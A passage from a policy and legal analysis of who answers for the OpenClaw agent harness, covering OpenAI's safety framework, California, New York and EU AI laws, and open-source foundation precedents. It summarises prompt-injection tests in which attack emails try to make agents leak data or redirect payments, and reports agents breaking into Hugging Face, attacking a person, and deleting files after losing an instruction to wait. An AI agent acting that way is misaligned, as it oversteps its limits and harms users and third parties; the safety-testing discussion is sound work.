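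The phrase "any agentic system" comes in a list of OpenAI's own deployments, so it doesn't seem to cover OpenClaw, which the OpenClaw Foundation publishes. OpenAI can't promise to hold back a program that somebody else releases. Even if OpenAI owned OpenClaw, the framework might not apply, because connecting a model to WhatsApp and a mailbox doesn't obviously make it better at designing a pathogen.

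Other people's harnesses do matter indirectly. OpenAI tests its models with "the best presently-available scaffolds" (roughly, harnesses), because an attacker would use the best one available. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do and promises to reassess as harnesses improve. If OpenClaw made an OpenAI model much better at hacking, OpenAI would have to reassess the model. But these tests measure the most a model can do for a determined attacker, not whether the tax records an accountant holds for a client are safe.

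Some of OpenAI's safeguards also work better than others in harnesses it doesn't control. OpenAI can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, and limit who gets access, whether the user is in ChatGPT or OpenClaw. But the framework also lists safeguards in which the surrounding system prevents harm by withholding the permissions the model would need. OpenAI can't count on those in OpenClaw, which by default runs commands on the user's own computer without a sandbox.

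The framework is due to change. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a version that better reflects future models and "the environments in which they operate". Those environments could include harnesses like OpenClaw, but most of the announcement is about the computers on which OpenAI trains and tests its models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

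Other labs' safety rules have a similar scope. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for what each company's own models can do. Both companies took harnesses into account when testing. Google DeepMind aimed to give a model suitable scaffolding so that the tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with it. Neither company promised to test or approve those systems once other people had built them.

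### What the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Programmers write OpenClaw's code rather than training it, so it can't be a frontier model, however capable the agents become. SB 53 therefore doesn't raise the question of whether a harness counts as AI, which could arise under California's ban on blaming the AI.

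OpenAI's duties under the act still cover its models when people run them in OpenClaw, even though someone else supplies the harness. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and running a model in OpenClaw is such a combination.

Those duties mostly involve publishing information. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, but OpenClaw is not known to have caused anything close to it.

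OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these duties for models it has released and some that it uses only internally. OpenAI looks for safety incidents in user complaints, press reports, and activity on and off its platform. A disaster involving an OpenClaw agent could therefore lead to an investigation even if OpenAI first learned of it from the press. If it qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would generally have 15 days to report it to the state.

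Legislators rewrote New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like California's law, it defines frontier models by the computing used to train them, so it doesn't cover a harness either.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. According to its recitals, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. OpenClaw supplies such components, so a working installation is probably an AI system. But the act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk uses, banned practices, and systems that must tell people they are dealing with a machine.

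If an employer used OpenClaw to sort job applications, the exemption wouldn't help, because the act treats recruitment as high-risk. The employer would probably have most of the duties, because someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider. The foundation would have a good argument that it isn't a provider, since the act, like the EU's product laws, mostly concerns commercial supply. Microsoft couldn't make that argument about Autopilot, the product it builds on OpenClaw.

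The act puts separate duties on companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that describes how to meet those duties. The code covers models, not systems, but it comes closer than the other rules to requiring OpenAI to test its models in OpenClaw. A company that signs the code agrees to test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those people will use. It must also take account of how people already use similar models, if it knows.

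OpenAI employs the man who leads OpenClaw, so it can hardly say it doesn't know about the project. It could say that testing in one of its own harnesses is equivalent to testing in OpenClaw. That would be reasonable for the large-scale risks the code is meant to address, such as help with biological weapons. It would be less convincing for the risk that an agent sends private files to a stranger, because that risk depends heavily on what the harness allows.

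### Codex inside OpenClaw

OpenClaw now includes Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents that write code and carry out commands. OpenClaw used to manage the exchange between model and tools itself, whichever model the user chose. In the spring, it announced that Codex would do this by default for OpenAI's models. OpenClaw's plugin comes with its own copy of Codex and starts it automatically, according to the project's documentation.

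When a user asks over WhatsApp for this month's newsletters to be archived, OpenClaw still receives the message, supplies the agent's memory and sends the reply. According to *Codex harness*, OpenClaw also still handles approvals. But Codex keeps track of the session, passes the result of each step back to the model, and compresses the conversation when it grows too long.

That last job matters because, when OpenClaw compressed Summer Yue's conversation, it lost her instruction to wait. If this happened now to someone using an OpenAI model with the default settings, OpenAI's software would do the compressing. The user could then argue that OpenAI had supplied two faulty components, the model and the program that managed its memory of the conversation.

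Codex's presence doesn't show that OpenAI controls OpenClaw, though. Codex is open source, and Nous Research also lets users run its agent, Hermes, on Codex. Hermes users have to turn this on, whereas OpenClaw uses Codex by default. That default is better evidence of OpenAI's influence than the code is, but it also has a technical explanation. OpenAI designs Codex around its own models, and OpenClaw's developers say they were tired of translating between two systems.

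Codex also comes with safety checks that OpenClaw users may never switch on. In one, auto-review, a second model checks certain risky commands and can block them. OpenClaw's developers chose to keep "unattended local automation practical by default" and let operators opt into reviewed approvals. With the default settings, an OpenClaw agent running on OpenAI's software therefore lacks some of OpenAI's protections, though its user might reasonably assume it has them.

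The table shows how far the rules reach in four situations.

| Situation | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs an OpenAI model in OpenClaw | Covers the model | Cover OpenAI as the model's developer |
| Someone runs a rival's model in OpenClaw | Doesn't apply, though the rival may have its own framework | Cover the rival, if the model is powerful enough |
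| Codex runs OpenAI's model inside OpenClaw | Covers the model, and could cover Codex if a change greatly increased what the agent can do | Cover the model; the EU code bears on how OpenAI tests it |
| Claw Labs staff write code for OpenClaw | Doesn't clearly apply | Put no direct duty on OpenAI for the code |

When the agent runs on a rival's model, supervision varies widely. Anthropic trained the model behind the Australian gym incident and could have seen what passed through its servers. If the user had downloaded an open model and run it at home, no company would have monitored it.

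Suppose Claw Labs, Steinberger's team at OpenAI, writes a feature that lets an agent spend up to $500 without asking. If OpenAI adds it to one of its own agents, the company's safety staff will presumably test it. If the team sends the same code to OpenClaw, OpenAI's published rules don't clearly require any test, and the project's maintainers may be the only people who check it. OpenAI's employees can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework, but sending OpenClaw untested code probably wouldn't be one.

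### Safety tests for Dots and for OpenClaw

Of the products OpenAI sells, Dots are the most similar to OpenClaw. They are agents that work around the clock, can be reached by text message, email and Slack, and start tasks without being asked each time. OpenAI published their safety tests in September as an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a lab's report on the tests and safeguards behind a release.

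Much of the appendix is about prompt injection. In one test, each of 100 simulated Dots received 500 emails, of which 166 contained attacks written by another AI. The attacks tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, the attacking AI kept rewriting an email in response to the agent's behaviour, and none of 2,638 attempts worked.

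Human testers did better than the AI attacker, finding weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and when Dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain but considers them hard to exploit.

Other tests measured mistakes made without any attacker. When OpenAI changed an agent's permissions or task partway through a job, the agent adapted in 45 of 49 cases. Dots did worse as they had to keep track of more tasks with different limits. They committed moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of trials with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of those trials ended in a severe breach. These results matter to anyone who leaves an agent running for weeks, and the failure closely resembles what went wrong for Yue.

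OpenAI also compared Dots with Codex, using the same model in both. On a set of especially difficult workplace tasks, the model seriously misbehaved at a similarly low rate in each (0.84% for Dots). This suggests that changing the harness needn't make much difference. But OpenAI designed both harnesses and gave both a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, so the result is weak evidence about a harness that runs commands without asking.

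OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and had an interest in good results. Still, the tests describe how the agent behaves, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership had to approve the safeguards before Dots went on sale. Similarly, when OpenAI launched an earlier agent in July 2025, it added safeguards specific to that product and treated the launch as High capability for biological and chemical risks, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

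Nothing equivalent appears to exist for OpenClaw. The project publishes its security policy, its advisories, the results of the Trail of Bits audit, and a scorecard that rates how mature each feature is. OpenClaw's blog describes a "Skill Card" for every skill on ClawHub, which shows what the skill does and where it came from. These help people judge the code, but someone choosing between Dots and OpenClaw can't compare how often each obeys a malicious email, even if both run on GPT-6 Astra, because nobody seems to have published that test for OpenClaw.

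Testing OpenClaw's default settings with two or three popular models would be useful to many people, because most new users start from those settings. The results may not apply to every installation, since users choose the model, the skills and the permissions, whereas OpenAI controls nearly everything about Dots.

It would also help to know whether Dots contain any OpenClaw code. No public evidence suggests that any OpenAI product does. OpenAI describes Dots as built on its existing models and agents, and when OpenClaw listed products based on its code in July, it included some from Microsoft and NVIDIA but none from OpenAI. This isn't conclusive, because Claw Labs works on improvements that the two organisations share. The MIT licence also requires a notice only in copies of the code, so a company that ran some of it on its own servers wouldn't have to tell anyone.

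OpenAI is trialing OpenClaw Enterprise internally. The company requires monitoring whenever its staff use an Astra model with tools, so that monitoring should cover an OpenClaw agent running on Astra inside OpenAI. OpenAI's employees may therefore be better protected from a misbehaving OpenClaw agent than most of the public.

### How a lab can influence a harness it doesn't own

OpenAI can still affect what OpenClaw agents do, because it decides who may use its models and on what terms. Its usage policies forbid harmful activities such as attacking other people's computers, whichever program sends the request. OpenAI can suspend the account of anyone who breaks these policies, and an agent that depends on that account then stops working until its owner finds another supplier.

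OpenAI can enforce its policies only if it notices misuse. The company monitors Astra for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's interests, including when people reach it through other companies' software. But OpenAI's guide for programmers describes this monitoring as asynchronous, meaning that actions aren't held up while they are checked. An agent could empty an inbox before anyone saw the alert. The anonymous owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

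OpenAI can also withhold particular abilities. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would first give the model's most advanced cybersecurity skills only to a group of testers. Connecting Astra to a different harness, such as OpenClaw, doesn't by itself give a user those skills. This may be the most reliable form of control a lab has, because it doesn't depend on the harness's developers or on catching misuse afterwards.

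Price matters too. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, so they had to pay separately to use Claude there. Anthropic said this was because it hadn't designed its subscriptions for such heavy use. It has changed its terms for outside tools more than once in 2026, so these details may be out of date.

OpenAI, by contrast, lets people run OpenClaw on a ChatGPT subscription. "You should not have to pay twice for the same model," OpenClaw's developers wrote. Neither company presented its choice as a safety measure, but either could use its control over subscription access to promote safety. OpenAI could, for instance, let people use a subscription with OpenClaw only if they had turned on reviewed approvals.

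A rule like that could backfire if it drove people to less supervised models. Suppose 1,000 operators using OpenAI's models cause ten harmful incidents a year. Reviewed approvals would halve that rate, but operators who dislike the rule could switch to an unmonitored model on their own machine, where the rate is double the original. If 200 of them leave, the total falls from ten incidents to eight. If 500 leave, it rises to 12.5. With these invented figures, the rule causes more incidents than it prevents once more than a third of the operators leave.

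A sponsor can also attach conditions to its support. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) offers projects in the company's Patch the Planet programme credits for using OpenAI models and "conditional access to Codex Security", but doesn't state the conditions. Nobody has published the terms on which OpenAI gives OpenClaw money and computing, so they may or may not include safety conditions.

OpenAI could reasonably ask the foundation to turn the sandbox on for new users as a condition of next year's funding, which would mostly benefit the users. If it asked for its own models to appear first in the set-up menu, that would mostly benefit OpenAI, and the foundation would risk its charitable status by agreeing. Many conditions would be harder to classify. For example, making auto-review compulsory would protect people but also tie OpenClaw more closely to Codex.

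### Should labs extend their safety rules to projects they sponsor?

People who want OpenAI to extend its rules to OpenClaw can point to the company's own practice. OpenAI tested Astra thoroughly, then tested it again in Dots, because a model that works for days with access to someone's email poses new risks. OpenClaw gives the model similar access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI knows the model better than anyone outside the company, has already built the tests, and employs the person who makes OpenClaw's technical decisions.

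They also worry that a lab whose rules cover only its own products could let a sponsored project try features that the lab's safety staff would have blocked, then copy the popular ones. Megan Garcia made a similar allegation about Character Technologies and Google's safety rules. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses OpenClaw this way, but the company's published rules wouldn't clearly prevent it.

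The main argument against applying the Preparedness Framework to OpenClaw is that it would give OpenAI control over a charity's releases. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releases under the framework, so it could delay a new version of OpenClaw, including one that mainly improved support for Claude. The foundation says it wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", open to every lab's models, which it could hardly claim if one lab had a veto. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent might also want a veto, and a project that releases new versions every few days couldn't wait for four companies' safety committees.

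OpenAI would have its own reasons to refuse. A company that approves every release looks much more like the party in charge, which is what a claimant would need to prove. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make developers, hosting companies, deployers and users "secure the systems they control". Under that principle, OpenAI would answer for the model and each operator for their own copy of OpenClaw. The principle wouldn't settle who answers for the default settings, because who controls them is disputed.

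The objection to a veto is strong, but it doesn't apply to testing. OpenAI could run its email attacks against a standard OpenClaw installation using Astra and publish the results, and the foundation would still decide what to change. This would probably take fairly little work, because OpenAI has already adapted some of its tests from another product to Dots. The foundation has set up a council on evaluations with outside organisations, and could ask Anthropic and Google to run the same tests on their own models so that OpenAI wasn't evaluating its own work.

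OpenAI could also make a rule for its own staff. Before Claw Labs offered OpenClaw a feature that gave agents new powers, such as spending money, the feature would have to pass the same checks as one meant for Dots. The foundation could still accept a similar feature from anyone else, so the rule would restrict OpenAI without giving it more say over OpenClaw.

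## What happened at other company-backed foundations

Companies were giving popular free software to foundations long before OpenAI began to support OpenClaw, and some of that software has since had serious failures. The useful facts about each project are who owned the name and the code, who employed the maintainers, where people reported flaws, and who paid or went to court afterwards. None of the cases below appears to have produced a ruling on whether a sponsor must pay for faults in free software. They still matter because a court deciding whether a foundation or a company took reasonable care will want to know what others in the same position normally do.

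### React and Meta

React is a free library for building the parts of a website that people see and click on. Facebook, now Meta, published it in 2013, and Meta (2025) counted more than 50 million websites and products that use it. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would give React to a new React Foundation inside the Linux Foundation, a large nonprofit that houses many open-source projects. Programmers had worried that a few companies dominated React. According to *Meta will move React to Linux Foundation to address vendor dominance fears* (2025), 14 of the 21 people on React's core team worked at Meta and five worked at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, a popular framework based on React.

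On 29 November, before the transfer, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw through Meta's bug bounty. It let anyone run programs on a React server, without logging in, by sending a specially written request. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, had a severity score of 10.0 out of 10, and people soon called it React2Shell. Hosting companies put temporary blocks in place while the team prepared to publish the fix. The project's notice, React (2025), gives the date of each step.

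Other researchers then studied the repaired code and found two more flaws, which a second notice, React (2025), describes.

| | Takeover of the server | Leak of source code | Server made to hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to Meta | 29 November | 3 December | 4 December |
| Confirmed | 30 November | 6 December | 6 December |
| First fix written | 1 December | 7 December | 7 December |
| Fix published | 3 December | 11 December | 11 December |
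| Days from report to repair | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The first attempt to stop servers hanging was incomplete, so the people who updated fastest had to update again.

Meta owned React throughout. *The React Foundation* (Carroll, 2026) announced the change of ownership only on 24 February. Governments disagreed about whose software it was. The US catalogue of exploited flaws listed Meta as the vendor on 5 December, according to GCVE. Ten days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *React security advisory (AV25-834)* (2025) credited the second notice to the React Foundation, which didn't launch for another ten weeks. The confusion doesn't seem to have delayed the repair, probably because Meta employed both the security staff who received the report and most of the people who could fix the code, which is a decent argument for keeping a sponsor closely involved.

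Vercel did much of the remaining work. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes how Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, organised the response with the large cloud companies, mostly through personal contacts. Vercel also offered $50,000 for each new way past the filter protecting its customers, and paid $1 million for 20 of them. Meta has promised the React Foundation a little over $3 million across five years, or about $600,000 a year, along with engineers' time. Vercel was protecting its own business and could draw on it to spend $1 million at short notice, which a foundation living on $600,000 a year could not do.

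The losses fell on organisations that ran React. Attackers had hit more than 60 of them by mid-December. In March 2026 LexisNexis, which sells legal and business information, confirmed a breach after a hacker leaked 2 GB of its files, which reportedly covered about 400,000 people. According to *LexisNexis Breach* (2026), the hacker claimed to have used React2Shell against an application that LexisNexis hadn't updated. If the claim is true, LexisNexis had probably had more than two months to install the fix. According to IDStrong's *What You Need to Know about the LexisNexis Data Breach* (2026), there was no known class action by mid-March, though one law firm was looking into claims. There appears to be no public suit against Meta over the flaw. People who hold the first view would expect this, since the maintainers had published a fix and LexisNexis held the data.

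The React Foundation has made less difference than its launch might suggest. Under the plan in *Introducing the React Foundation* (Webster, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), it looks after the trademarks, code repositories and automated tests. But the code didn't leave Meta's GitHub account until around June 2026, according to *This Week In React 285* (Seb and Jan). The React team and Vercel jointly disclosed more security flaws in May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

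Eight companies have seats on the React Foundation's board, including Meta, Vercel, Microsoft and Huawei. The board doesn't decide what goes into React, which Carroll says will "always" be up to the people who write it. Meta can therefore keep a great deal of influence by employing many of those people. OpenAI's influence over OpenClaw also comes mainly through an employee. But Meta has said how much it will pay and for how long, whereas Altman's post, which Mijares Torres quotes, promised only that OpenAI would "continue to support" OpenClaw.

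The React Foundation also isn't a free-standing organisation. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), a company called LF Projects, LLC hosts React. A claimant would therefore have to work out which of several related bodies to sue, whereas the OpenClaw Foundation is a single body.

### The fake package at PyTorch

Meta had made a similar transfer three years earlier. In September 2022 it gave PyTorch, free software for building and training AI models, to a new PyTorch Foundation, also inside the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined Meta on the first board. The Linux Foundation took over the trademark, while most of the leading maintainers stayed on Meta's payroll.

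That December, somebody got malicious code into PyTorch without changing PyTorch's own code. The project publishes experimental "nightly" versions, which at the time relied on a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept torchtriton in its own store and had not registered the name on PyPI, the public store for Python software. A stranger registered the name there and uploaded a malicious package under it. When people installed a nightly version, the standard installer gave priority to the public package over the real one.

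The fake package collected the user's settings, passwords file, login keys and up to 1,000 files from their home folder, according to Bitdefender. It sent them out disguised as requests for website addresses. Anyone who installed a nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December was at risk. PyTorch's maintainers told users to uninstall it, removed the nightly versions that depended on torchtriton, renamed their own package and took over the name on PyPI.

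A person who claimed responsibility apologised, saying it had been security research that collected too much and that they had reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December. If that is true, they reported it to the project's former owner three months after the company had given the project away. Researchers send reports to whoever they think will act, and Meta had a well-known bug bounty while the PyTorch Foundation was new. Someone who found a flaw in OpenClaw might contact OpenAI for the same reason, so OpenAI needs a reliable way to pass such reports on to the foundation.

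No victim appears to have sued the PyTorch Foundation or Meta. The losses would have been hard to prove, since people whose login keys were stolen may never have learned whether anybody used them. The person who uploaded the package was the obvious wrongdoer, as the author of a malicious skill would be. But the maintainers had left the package's name unclaimed, so a victim could have argued that they were also careless.

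### Log4j's volunteers

Log4j is a small free program that other software uses to record what it does. The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity, owns the name and publishes the code. Large companies sponsor Apache, but the foundation doesn't pay people to write its software. In 2021 a handful of people maintained Log4j in their spare time, and most of them had programming jobs elsewhere.

In 2013 a contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look things up on other computers when a message contained a certain pattern of text. An attacker could type that pattern into a chat window, and when the program logged it, Log4j would fetch and run the attacker's code. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The details became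 public on 9 December, and the volunteers released a fix the next day, 16 days after the report. They needed three more releases that month to close the remaining gaps.

One of the maintainers complained online that people were insulting them over unpaid work, and over a feature they disliked but had kept because existing users relied on it. OpenClaw's maintainers are in a similar position when users object to tighter settings, though some of them are paid.

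The US government asked its new Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company security experts, to investigate. The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability", meaning that unrepaired copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*. It made 19 recommendations, according to CyberScoop. The board thought that volunteers trained in secure programming might have spotted the danger in 2013, and it wanted government and industry to spend more on open-source security. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* also has an appendix on "communications overload", which is probably a problem for OpenClaw's operators too, because new versions come out every few days.

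The board could establish what had happened without a lawsuit, though it couldn't fine anyone or order them to pay. A similar body would be valuable after a serious accident with an agent, when the operator, the foundation and the model's supplier would each have part of the record. But the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

Users paid most of the cost of the repair. One federal department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, which comes to $3.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to protect customers' data from the flaw, but it didn't threaten Apache.

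The FTC cited Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had failed to install a fix for Struts, another free Apache program. Hackers broke in about two months after the fix came out and stole the details of some 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC and other authorities. Nobody appears to have sued Apache over either flaw.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't reported the Log4j flaw to the ministry, according to Chinese press reports that ZDNet cites. Chen, the Alibaba Cloud employee who found the flaw, had told the maintainers privately, as most projects ask researchers to do. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that China had exploited the flaw before it became public. But the suspension gives other Chinese companies,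 including Tencent, a reason to report flaws to the ministry quickly.

Apache was in some respects a model steward. It received the report, fixed the code and kept any one company from controlling the name. But none of the companies that relied on Log4j had made sure anyone was paid to check it. A German government fund began paying for some of the work in 2023.

### WordPress and Automattic

Unlike Log4j, which had an independent foundation and little money, WordPress has had plenty of company money, but its foundation's independence is in dispute. WordPress is free software that runs a large share of the world's websites. Its co-founder, Matt Mullenweg, is also chief executive of Automattic, which sells WordPress services. In 2010 Automattic announced that it had given the WordPress trademark to a charity, the WordPress Foundation. The foundation in turn gave Automattic an exclusive licence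 to use the name commercially. Mullenweg sits on the foundation's board and personally controls WordPress.org, the website from which most WordPress sites get their updates.

In September 2024 Mullenweg demanded that WP Engine, a rival hosting company, pay to use the WordPress name. According to PPC Land, he allegedly threatened a "scorched earth nuclear approach" if it didn't agree within 24 hours to pay tens of millions of dollars. He then cut the company off from WordPress.org and took over the page for one of its most popular add-ons. WP Engine's customers, who had no part in the dispute, could no longer easily install updates, including security fixes.

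WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg that October. In December 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered them to restore WP Engine's access. She wrote that Mullenweg's conduct was "designed to induce breach or disruption", according to Tech.co's *Judge Tells WordPress to Quit Interfering With WP Engine*. She was not persuaded by Automattic's argument that WP Engine had chosen to depend on a website it didn't control.

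In September 2025 the judge permanently dismissed WP Engine's attempted extortion claim because she knew of no binding authority that allowed such a lawsuit in California. She also dismissed the monopoly claims. She rejected the trademark misuse claim because misuse is only a defence, which WP Engine can still raise, according to Search Engine Journal. The defamation and fraud claims survived, as Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025) reported. According to Post Status' *Matt Declares a Legal Win v. WP Engine*, nine claims were going forward and WP Engine could rewrite others.

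Automattic countersued in October 2025. In *Defending Open Source* (2025), the company accuses WP Engine of "sustained trademark misuse" and of profiting from goodwill that Automattic and the foundation had built. WP Engine told PPC Land that it used the name to refer to the software, as others in the industry do. In April 2026, a magistrate judge found that WP Engine "plausibly contends" that Mullenweg deleted relevant documents or let others delete them, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*. This seems to be the latest ruling to attract press coverage. No jury has decided who is right about the trademark or the threats.

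WP Engine also argues that Automattic never transferred the trademark to the foundation in 2010, according to HostingAdvice's *WP Engine Says Automattic Never Transferred the WordPress Trademark to Its Nonprofit*. If a court agreed, the public would have been wrong for more than a decade about who owned the name. There are also doubts about OpenClaw's newer trademark, because the company that applied for it in the UK was neither OpenAI nor the foundation. Publishing the transfer documents now would cost much less than a dispute over them in 2036.

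The WordPress case is mainly evidence about overlapping roles. WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg over their own actions, and the charity's existence didn't protect them. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who used a position at OpenClaw to harm a rival could expose OpenAI to a claim unrelated to product safety. The case is poor evidence of what a person with deleted files could claim, because it isn't about faulty code.

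WordPress also shows how quickly a sponsor can withdraw. Automattic had been contributing nearly 4,000 hours of staff time a week. In January 2025 it cut this to about 45 hours, partly blaming the lawsuit. It returned at the end of May. The code remained free throughout and other people kept it running, but development slowed. The OpenClaw Foundation has its own engineers, which would reduce the effect of a similar withdrawal.

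### Ruby Central and Shopify

Ruby Central is a US nonprofit that organises conferences for users of the Ruby programming language and runs RubyGems.org, where they download add-ons called gems. It also paid several maintainers of the RubyGems software. But it had never clearly owned the code, and the maintainers controlled the GitHub account where it was kept.

In 2025 the company Sidekiq withdrew its $250,000-a-year sponsorship of the nonprofit Ruby Central because of Ruby Central's choice of conference speaker. This left Ruby Central heavily dependent on Shopify, whose online shopping platform runs on Ruby. On 9 September a maintainer renamed the GitHub account after Ruby Central and gave one of its staff an owner's powers. On 18 September Ruby Central removed the other maintainers' access and limited administrative control to its own employees and contractors, according to Slashdot's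 *Open Source Turmoil*.

Joel Drapper, a Ruby developer, wrote that Shopify had put "immense financial pressure" on Ruby Central to take control. An anonymous source told Drapper that companies had discussed long-term funding on condition that certain maintainers left. Another source confirmed that a meeting took place but not what it was about. Ruby Central said it acted because it had a duty to protect the service, and because an audit had raised concerns about attackers getting malicious code into gems.

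The *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) gives a more favorable account of Ruby Central than Drapper does. It describes a botched attempt to revoke access from people who had announced they were leaving. Access to the live service was closely tied to access to the code, and Ruby Central didn't have the administrator permissions to separate the two. The report concedes that the process was "drawn out and poorly communicated", and six paid contributors walked out.

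These accounts are less opposed than the people giving them, since a nonprofit can have both a real security problem and a sponsor that insists on a particular solution. The best evidence of pressure comes from Freedom Dumlao, a member of Ruby Central's board. Heise's *Who owns an open source project?* quotes him as saying that by voting against the takeover he would have "started the process of shutting down Ruby Central". Heise adds that Shopify's demands may have been well meant, since few companies depend on Ruby so heavily.

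If Dumlao was right, the board was legally free to refuse but could hardly afford to. Shopify didn't need a board seat or a contract giving it control. Someone examining the OpenClaw Foundation's bylaws could miss this sort of influence, and the foundation's accounts would be more informative.

The takeover also caused a security problem. Ruby Central later admitted that it had not changed the login details for the service's main cloud account. One of the people it had removed still had access, and told Ruby Central so on 30 September. In October the core team that develops the Ruby language took over the RubyGems code, while Ruby Central kept running the service. No court appears to have ruled on any of this.

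### What OpenAI gave the Agentic AI Foundation

OpenAI helped start a different kind of foundation two months before it hired Steinberger. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with one founding project each from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to connect to tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine.

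OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for text files that tell a coding agent how a particular project works, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. An AGENTS.md file can contain bad instructions but can't run anything itself, so it was the least likely of the three donations to lead to a lawsuit. Goose is much closer to OpenClaw because it combines a language model with tools that act on a computer.

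The three companies are Platinum members, the highest tier, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, according to InfoQ (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced another 97 members and a board chair, David Nalley. The board of such a foundation normally controls the budget, while each project's maintainers control the code. OpenAI therefore shares control of the budget with several direct competitors.

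OpenClaw depends more on one person. Its founder still has the final say on technical matters, works for a donor, and answers to a board whose full membership isn't public. There may be good reasons for this. A foundation that sells seats to large companies gives them most of the influence, whereas OpenClaw's major donors include a university. A small organisation can also hire engineers and change direction quickly. But the OpenClaw Foundation could keep these advantages and still publish its directors' names and employers, as the Agentic AI Foundation does.

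Joining the Agentic AI Foundation wouldn't have settled who controls OpenClaw either. Anthropic's staff led the work on MCP when it moved to that foundation, and Meta's staff led React and PyTorch when those projects moved to foundations. A neutral owner can stop a company from taking back a project's name, but it can't make other companies assign programmers to the project.

### How far the precedents apply to an agent

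| Project | Who held the name and code | Who employed the maintainers | Where flaw reports went | Who paid or was sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | Meta until February 2026, then the React Foundation | Mostly Meta, some Vercel | Meta's bug bounty | Organisations running React bore the losses; Vercel paid $1 million in bounties |
| PyTorch | The Linux Foundation | Mostly Meta | The project, though one finder says they went to Meta | No known suit |
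| Log4j | The Apache Software Foundation | Other companies; their Log4j work was unpaid | Apache | Users paid for repairs; China suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud |
| WordPress | Disputed; Automattic says it gave the trademark to the WordPress Foundation | Automattic employed many | WordPress's own security team | WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg over their conduct |
| RubyGems | Unclear until the Ruby core team took over the code | Ruby Central paid several | The RubyGems security team | No known ruling |
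| Agentic AI Foundation projects | The Linux Foundation | Mostly the companies that gave them | Each project's maintainers | No known suit |
| OpenClaw | The foundation holds the project; ownership of the trademark is unclear | OpenAI, the OpenClaw Foundation, Microsoft and others | The project | No known suit |

The React, PyTorch and Log4j cases suggest a working custom in which maintainers fix the code without pay, companies with customers to protect help them, and an organisation that doesn't install the fix is accountable to the people whose data it lost. A sponsor that followed this custom could argue that it had behaved as responsible companies do. That argument would carry some weight, though courts sometimes find that a whole industry has been careless.

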